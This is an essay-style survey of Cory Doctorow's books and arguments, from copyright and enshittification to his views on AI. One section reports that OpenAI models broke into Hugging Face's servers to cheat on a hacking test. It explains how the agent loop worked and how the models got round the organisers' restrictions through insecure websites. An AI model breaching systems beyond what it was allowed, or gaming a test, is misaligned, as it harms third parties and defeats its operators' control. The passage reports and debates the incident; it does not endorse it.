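*Information Doesn't Want to Be Free* (2014) is advice for artists and an argument about copyright. Doctorow organises it around three "laws". The first is that if someone puts a lock on your property and won't give you the key, the lock isn't for your benefit. The second is that fame won't make an artist rich, but nobody can get paid without it. The third is that information doesn't want to be free, but people do. He also thinks that locks encourage piracy, because pirated copies come without that nuisance. He compares an artist online with a busker, because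 many passers-by listen and walk on but enough put money in the hat. The comparison is weaker for work that costs a lot to make before anyone sees it, such as a feature film.

*How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) is a reply to Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard professor who had popularised the term in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Zuboff argued that companies such as Google collect data about people's behaviour, use it to predict what they will do, and increasingly use the predictions to change what they do. She saw this as a new and "rogue" form of capitalism that threatens free will. Doctorow argued that she was taking the companies' own marketing at face value. Data makes it much easier for someone selling refrigerators to find the few people who are about to buy one, which is valuable to the seller, but it does not make anyone want a refrigerator. He thinks that when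 a platform does control what people believe, it is mostly because it has no serious competitors. For example, if nearly everyone uses Google, its top result will seem to be the answer.

The two therefore disagree about remedies. Doctorow wants to break up the big companies, while Zuboff has warned that this could just produce more companies that spy on people. He answers that smaller companies would have less money and influence to block privacy laws. That is plausible, but small companies can lobby together, so a privacy law would still be needed alongside a break-up.

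*Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022), written with the Australian law professor Rebecca Giblin, argues that artists earn so little, even though copyright is stronger than ever, because a few companies stand between artists and audiences in music, books and other fields, and can dictate terms to both. Giving an artist more rights doesn't help much when a company can demand them in the contract. Giblin and Doctorow compare it to giving extra lunch money to a child whom bullies rob every day. They would rather let artists inspect the accounts, bargain collectively and recover their rights after a fixed time.

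In *The Internet Con* (2023), Doctorow applies his case for interoperability to the large platforms. People stay on a social network they dislike because leaving means losing touch with everyone there. If they could move to another service and still exchange messages with the friends they left, the network would have to treat them better. He wants laws that require large platforms to provide such connections and that protect outsiders who build them without permission. Kirkus Reviews (2023) calls the book a "small-l libertarian battle cry". The phrase fits the book's dislike of locks, but Doctorow also wants governments to regulate and break up companies, which few libertarians would accept.

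### Enshittification

Doctorow first used the word "enshittification" on Pluralistic in late 2022 to describe the decay of platforms, and a post about TikTok in January 2023 made the word famous. His book *Enshittification* followed in October 2025. Facebook is one of his main examples.

When Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, it treated its users well. It showed them what their friends posted and promised more privacy than its rival MySpace. People joined because their friends were there, and soon they could not leave without persuading all those friends to move to the same place at the same time. Facebook could then treat users worse to benefit its business customers. It offered advertisers cheap, precise targeting based on users' personal data, and it sent news publishers many readers by showing their articles to people who had never asked for them. Once advertisers and publishers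 also depended on Facebook, it treated them worse too. Advertisers paid more for less reliable results, and publishers had to put more and more of each article on Facebook itself and pay to reach their own followers. Users got only as many posts from friends as it took to keep them from leaving.

Companies have always wanted to make more money, so greed alone can't explain why this happened when it did. Doctorow's explanation is that four things used to hold them back and no longer do:

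- **Competition.** Governments let large companies buy their rivals, as Facebook bought Instagram in 2012.
- **Regulation.** A handful of dominant companies can agree on what they want from governments and pay for the lobbying.
- **Interoperability.** Laws on digital locks and other rules make it risky to offer users a way round a platform's bad behaviour.
- **Workers.** Skilled staff could refuse to make a product worse when they were hard to replace, but mass layoffs weakened their position.

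Investors add to the pressure. According to Larkin's report on Doctorow's Harvard talk, shares in a growing technology company can sell for twice as much, relative to earnings, as shares in a mature one, and many employees are paid partly in shares. A company that has run out of new users therefore has strong reasons to appear to be still growing.

To address these causes, Doctorow wants stricter merger control, privacy laws, stronger unions and a right to leave a platform without losing one's contacts. He would also require platforms to deliver what users ask for, so that someone who follows a newspaper sees its posts. According to the publisher's description in Allstora's listing for *Enshittification*, the blame lies with "specific policy choices" that governments can reverse. This is probably the book's most useful claim, because it gives readers something to demand besides better behaviour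 from executives.

The American Dialect Society made "enshittification" its word of the year for 2023, and Australia's Macquarie Dictionary did the same for 2024. The Oxford English Dictionary has since added it. Doctorow told the Harvard audience that the vulgarity helps because angry people who enjoy the word will then sit through the policy analysis. The book won the 2026 Locus Award for nonfiction, according to SFADB's *Locus Awards 2026*. The public votes for these awards, so the prize is better evidence that science-fiction readers like the book than that its economic arguments are sound.

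The theory's final stage is a problem. In the 2023 version, platforms abuse their users, then their business customers, and "then, they die", but Facebook, Amazon and Google have not died. By October 2026 Doctorow was describing the final state as a "brittle" equilibrium in which a mass exodus is always possible. This fits the facts better but is much harder to test, because a platform that keeps its users for another 20 years could still be brittle. People also now apply the word "enshittification" to almost anything that gets worse. Dan Piepenbring wrote in Harper's that the book seems "to explain every pungent odor wafting from Silicon Valley", a line of praise reprinted in Linden Tree Books' *Enshittification*. A theory that explains so much should also predict which services will not decay. Doctorow's four restraints suggest these are the services that users can easily leave, and comparing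 them with the others would be a fairer test than adding more examples of decline.

### Books due in 2027

*The Post-American Internet* is a sequel of sorts to *Enshittification*. Doctorow (2025) set out its argument in a blog post, saying that other countries' laws against breaking digital locks mainly protect American technology companies and should now be repealed. He gives the example of a 2012 Canadian law that he says bans farmers from fixing their own tractors. Canada relaxed the law in 2024 to let owners break locks for repairs, but Doctorow considers the change nearly useless because supplying the tools is still illegal. In February 2026 he expected the book to come out in early 2027. By late June he had sent his editor a fourth draft, and Doctorow (2026) gave the publication date only as 2027.

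The graphic novel of *Unauthorized Bread* has the firmest release date, 20 April 2027 in the United States. It adapts a novella from his collection *Radicalized* (2019). The novella is about Salima, a refugee in subsidised housing where the toaster accepts only "authorized bread". J.R. Doyle and Blue Delliquanti are the artists, according to Publishers Weekly's *Rights Report* (2026). On 4 December, the British publisher, SelfMadeHero, confirmed an April release in its *Spring Titles 2027*.

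A graphic novel of *Enshittification*, originally scheduled for 2026, is now due in 2027. *The Memex Method*, a collection of essays from Pluralistic, is also due in 2027, but Doctorow has postponed it several times to make way for books that grew out of the blog. He has mentioned a new story collection without giving a date, and is planning a *Little Brother* story about homemade insulin.

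## How he came to write about AI

Doctorow wrote stories about thinking machines long before ChatGPT. In them, the danger usually comes from whoever controls the machines, and he has argued much the same about real AI since 2020.

### Robots, uploaded minds and self-driving cars

Doctorow's story "I, Robot" (2005) takes its title from Isaac Asimov, whose robots are all made by one company and obey three laws, the first of which forbids them to harm people. Doctorow wondered what would stop anyone else from building a robot without the laws, and concluded that only a police state could. His hero is a detective in a North American dictatorship that permits only one brand of robot. The detective's ex-wife has defected to Eurasia, where engineers build what they like and the technology is far better. EFF, where Doctorow still worked, had made much the same objection to the broadcast flag.

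*The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), written with the British novelist Charles Stross, is a comedy about the singularity, a predicted moment when machines surpass human intelligence and progress becomes too fast for people to follow. Most of humanity has moved its minds into a cloud of computers in space. The cloud keeps sending inventions back to Earth, and Huw, a Welsh potter who hates technology, has to sit on a jury that decides whether to accept one. The title compares belief in the singularity to the Christian belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. Doctorow still calls people who expect superintelligence a "cult", a view he held long before today's chatbots.

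"Car Wars" (2016) is about self-driving cars whose owners are not allowed to change the software. Some teenagers change it anyway, and attackers are also able to use the controls that let the authorities overrule a driver. All this goes wrong without any machine becoming conscious. The story applies Doctorow's case against DRM to a machine that can kill its passengers.

### From machine learning to chatbots

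On 13 January 2020, about two weeks before he left Boing Boing, Doctorow described machine learning as part of the same bubble as virtual reality and cryptocurrency. Machine learning is the method behind today's AI, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In a Locus column that July, he wrote that he could see no path from better machine learning to general AI, a machine that could do any mental work a person can. He compared the idea to expecting better horse breeding to lead to an engine. In a November column for Locus, he argued that machine learning finds correlations without any theory of what causes them, so it is good at predicting more of the same but bad at handling anything new.

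Doctorow still makes both arguments. In his 2026 book, he uses the analogy of a horse that will never foal a locomotive, and in *Textured* (2026), a September post on Pluralistic, he attributes the limits of chatbots to "theory-free" statistics. But the horse analogy assumes its conclusion, because nobody has shown that general intelligence needs something a program can't learn from examples, in the way that an engine needs parts no horse has.

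Doctorow brought workers into the argument with "Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI", on 17 February 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made large language models (LLMs) famous. These programs, the basis of today's chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Doctorow calls an LLM a "word-guessing program", but he was impressed early on. In his Locus column *Plausible Sentence Generators* (2023), he described how an airline had stranded him overnight in New York, and how he later found himself "accidentally using" an LLM to write some prose, which was better than he expected.

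That November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Many people explained the affair as a fight between "doomers", who fear that AI could kill everyone, and accelerationists, who want to build it as fast as possible. Doctorow wrote on Pluralistic that both camps believe chatbots are on their way to becoming enormously powerful, which he doubted. He thought it more important to listen to researchers who study the harm that AI already does.

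In December 2023 Doctorow asked in Locus what kind of bubble AI is. Some bubbles leave something useful behind. WorldCom, a telephone company, raised billions by fraud and laid optical fibre with the money, and Doctorow now gets his home internet over some of it. Enron, he says, left almost nothing, and he expects the same of cryptocurrency. He put AI somewhere in between. He doubted its profits because jobs where mistakes hardly matter don't pay much, and well-paid ones, such as reading medical scans, need an expert to check the machine, which uses up much of the saving.

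### Centaurs and the summer reading list

By 2025 Doctorow wanted to explain why some people love AI tools while others find them a misery. *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, a post that accompanied his September Locus column, used a newspaper supplement as an example. In May, American newspapers had published a summer reading list full of books that a chatbot had made up. The freelance writer whose name was on it apologised, and people made fun of him online.

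Jason Koebler, a journalist at 404 Media, then noticed that the same man had written nearly all of the 64-page supplement. Koebler had worked on similar lists as an intern, when the work took three interns, an experienced journalist to oversee them and a department of fact-checkers. The freelancer was doing the work of dozens of people, which Doctorow thinks nobody could manage without AI. In practice, the freelancer had to check the machine's work too quickly to do it properly, and take the blame for its mistakes. That made him a reverse centaur, a person who serves as a machine's assistant.

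Doctorow uses himself as an example of a centaur, a person assisted by a machine. He wanted to quote something from a podcast but couldn't remember which one. So he transcribed 30 hours of audio on his laptop with Whisper, a free program from OpenAI. He then searched the text for the quotation and checked it against the recording. He had chosen the tool himself and could have stopped using it if it hadn't helped.

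The reading list is a slightly awkward example. According to *Human cost of AI bubble outweighs tech's potential* (Field, 2026), a review in the Winnipeg Free Press, Doctorow tells centaurs from reverse centaurs by asking whether workers control their own use of the tool. Doctorow admits he doesn't know whether anyone told the freelancer to use AI. If nobody did, the freelancer made a bad choice under pressure rather than having a machine forced on him. Amazon's delivery drivers, who appear in the book, fit the definition better. They have to sign in to at least nine apps, which score them on things like braking and swerving.

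### The book's argument

Doctorow wrote *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* in the summer of 2025 and lectured on it at the University of Washington that December. The book came out on 23 June 2026. He told Ars Technica, in *How to burst the AI bubble* (2026), that he had "made the tactical error of being sick of talking about AI", so he wrote a book about why people should stop asking him about it, and now he had to talk about the book. In 2025 he had given a more ambitious reason. He wanted to make critics of AI better at damaging the bubble.

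His explanation of the AI bubble starts with an idea from his work on monopoly, the pressure on mature companies to look as though they are still growing. Washington Monthly's *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI* (2026) gives the example of Google, which earned $132 billion in profit last year from businesses it already dominates. Google has little room left to grow in them, and AI gives it something new to promise investors.

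AI companies promise to replace workers. In the Washington lecture, Doctorow says the boss fires you, keeps half your salary and gives the other half to the AI company (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the book, he estimates what replacing radiologists would be worth. The United States has 32,000 of them, earning $360,000 each on average, so if employers would pay 80% of that for a machine, the market is worth $9.2 billion a year. Repeating this for every occupation gives a figure like the $16 trillion that the bank Morgan Stanley has put on AI ($13 trillion in the lecture). Doctorow objects that chatbots can help some of these workers but can't do their jobs.

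If so, it is odd that companies would buy them. In *AI solipsists and AI cynics* (2026), Doctorow answers that a company without serious competitors can deliberately make its product worse and keep its customers. This is enshittification again, but it also draws on his writing about labour. In *Enshittification*, skilled workers were one of the checks on companies, and a boss who believes a chatbot can replace them has less reason to listen to them.

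Doctorow's views on copyright affect what he proposes to do about AI more than what he thinks is wrong with it. Many writers and artists want AI companies to pay for the work they train on. Doctorow objects, as in *Chokepoint Capitalism*, that film studios and publishers would end up with any new right to charge for training. He would rather have stronger unions. That seems right for people who depend on a large studio, but less so for a novelist who has kept her rights and could license them herself.

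Finally, Doctorow thinks that a company warning that its product might end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. He had made a similar complaint about Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism. Criticism that repeats a seller's claims as warnings is called "criti-hype".

### A chatbot that looks for typos

In February 2026, Doctorow described on Pluralistic how he uses a language model to catch typos, a practice that upset some of his readers. He runs the model with Ollama, free software for ordinary computers. The model finds three or four typos in each post, often a missing or doubled word, but about half of what it flags is not a mistake.

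He expected complaints that LLMs are "fruits of the poisoned tree", so wicked in their origins that nobody should use them. He answered that everyone who owns a computer already relies on the transistor, whose co-inventor William Shockley was a racist. He argued that people should take a technology from its owners and make free versions rather than refuse to use it. He has said this about software for decades, and his case for interoperability is a form of the same argument. The comparison with Shockley is inexact because he is dead, while AI companies can still profit from public acceptance of their products. But Doctorow runs his model on his own machine and his use earns them nothing, so his argument defends his own use better than it defends paying for a chatbot.

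In *Discernment*, he reports that by late July strangers were seeking him out to tell him he was a bad person. Some complained about the climate, and he replied that checking a post uses no more energy than blurring a picture. Others worried about privacy, so he showed them network logs in which the program sent nothing out. When they said it would make him a worse writer, he posted versions of an essay from before and after the corrections. His posts are the only account of these exchanges, and his critics may have had better arguments than the ones he reports. He concedes elsewhere that creating such models does terrible harm to the climate, but he thinks that since they already exist, using them does little further harm.

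He also concluded that chatbots are useful only to people who know a subject well enough to spot the errors. He can judge a suggested comma but not a conversation between ChatGPT and the mathematician Terence Tao, so he would not ask a chatbot to teach him mathematics. He would let a maths teacher use one to write new test questions, provided she worked through them herself. This rule is sensible for essays and explanations but too strict for answers that are easier to check than to produce. A beginner can run a program to see whether it works, and software can verify a formal proof.

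### "No, it didn't 'go rogue'"

In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on a hacking test. Many reports compared this to Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. At a talk in Manchester in September, a man kept shouting that AI was "setting its own goals". Doctorow answered in *LLMs are real, AI is fake* (2026), relying largely on an explanation the computer scientist Cal Newport gave on a podcast.

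By this account, a simple program sends the chatbot a prompt describing it as a contestant in a hacking contest, and the chatbot suggests commands to start with. The program runs them, adds the results to the prompt and sends it back for the next step, repeating this until the attack succeeds or gets stuck. The chatbot has learned from years of published records of such contests, in some of which human teams got around the organisers' restrictions, for example by passing messages through insecure websites. Schoolgirls whose school had blocked chat programs once passed messages in a similar way, through the comments on an old blog post. The models' dramatic messages to one another also came from the contest records, since hackers like to show off.

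This may explain where the behaviour came from, but it doesn't show that the behaviour was harmless or that OpenAI was in control. Doctorow says that the chatbot isn't really directing the operation, yet by his own description it chooses every command and the simple program only passes them on. People who worry about rogue AI mostly mean a system that does damage its operators didn't intend, and a system can do that with tactics it copied from teenagers. Doctorow calls this a "very reckless" way to run such software. His account is more useful on who is to blame. Solove (2026), in *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, takes a similar point from the book, that describing AI as an uncontrollable monster draws attention away from the people who built and deployed it.

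Newport had argued that many AI executives sincerely believe they are about to create something godlike and are terrified of it. Five days later, in *On the sincerity of AI bosses* (2026), Doctorow partly conceded the point. He accepted that such believers exist, but said they share their boardrooms with cynics who use the same story to sell software and shares. That is quite possible, but it means he can't dismiss a warning just because it comes from an AI company. The executive giving it may be sincere, and even a cynic's warning could be true.

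### Reception

The press mostly liked the book. Washington Monthly called it "a worthwhile read, but not a seminal work", and less original than *Enshittification*. The reviewer, Anita Jain, works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, so she was likely to be sympathetic. She thought Doctorow had settled the question of superintelligence in two sentences, in which he says, in effect, that a bigger word-guessing program is still not a conscious being.

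People who worry about catastrophic AI can accept everything Doctorow writes about reverse centaurs and still reject his dismissal of their concern. A machine can be dangerous without being conscious, as a virus can, if it is good at pursuing a badly specified goal or at helping someone who wants to do harm. It also matters little that companies profit from the warnings, because oil companies would profit from a true report of an oil shortage. Doctorow could reply that speculative dangers draw attention away from people who are suffering now, but governments routinely prepare for disasters with a 1% chance of happening, and he has not shown that this one is less likely. The two concerns also overlap. Some safety researchers fear that people will gradually lose control as institutions hand more decisions to machines, and a workplace full of reverse centaurs would be an early stage of that.

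ICWA's *Who serves whom?*, a review by the historian of science Anna Gielas, was more critical of the book's practical advice. She found the diagnosis compelling but saw little that a reader could do "on Monday morning". She also regretted that Doctorow looks almost entirely at American workers, because he could have learned from German works councils and India's Self-Employed Women's Association how employees gain a say over machines. Doctorow would probably reply to the first complaint that individuals can't fix a structural problem by making better choices. That makes the second complaint more serious, because the foreign examples are the kind of collective solution he wants.

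### What has happened since

Doctorow's claims about what AI can do have held up worst. In his account of the hacking programs, the most likely result is that the chatbot makes a bad guess and gets stuck. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this figure had risen from about one hour in March 2025 to as many as 27, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so this doesn't show that a model can replace a radiologist. As Doctorow would point out, a model that fails half the time also needs someone to check its work. But if programs can complete several days' work, they can't usually be going wrong at an early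 step.

In *Why businesses lie about AI* (2026), Doctorow wrote that if a country lost all its chatbots tomorrow, its ministries and companies would carry on "with nary a hitch". The book also relies on a 2025 MIT study. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, quotes the study as finding that 95% of companies' AI projects had no measurable effect on profits. Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Customers may be wasting some of this money, but it is hard to believe that none of them would be much affected if the product disappeared.

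The same accounts better support his view that AI is a bubble. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after an operating profit in the one before, and its growth slowed sharply. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That is around 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company has to keep growing very fast to pay for it. However, a crash would not prove Doctorow right about the technology. Railways and the internet remained useful after their bubbles burst, and he expects AI to leave useful tools behind too.

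These figures don't measure who gains from automation. If a model can do 27 hours of a programmer's work, her employer could give her a shorter week, or dismiss three of her colleagues and have her check the work the model does in their place. Doctorow's distinction between centaurs and reverse centaurs applies in both cases, and it matters more if the machine is good at the job.
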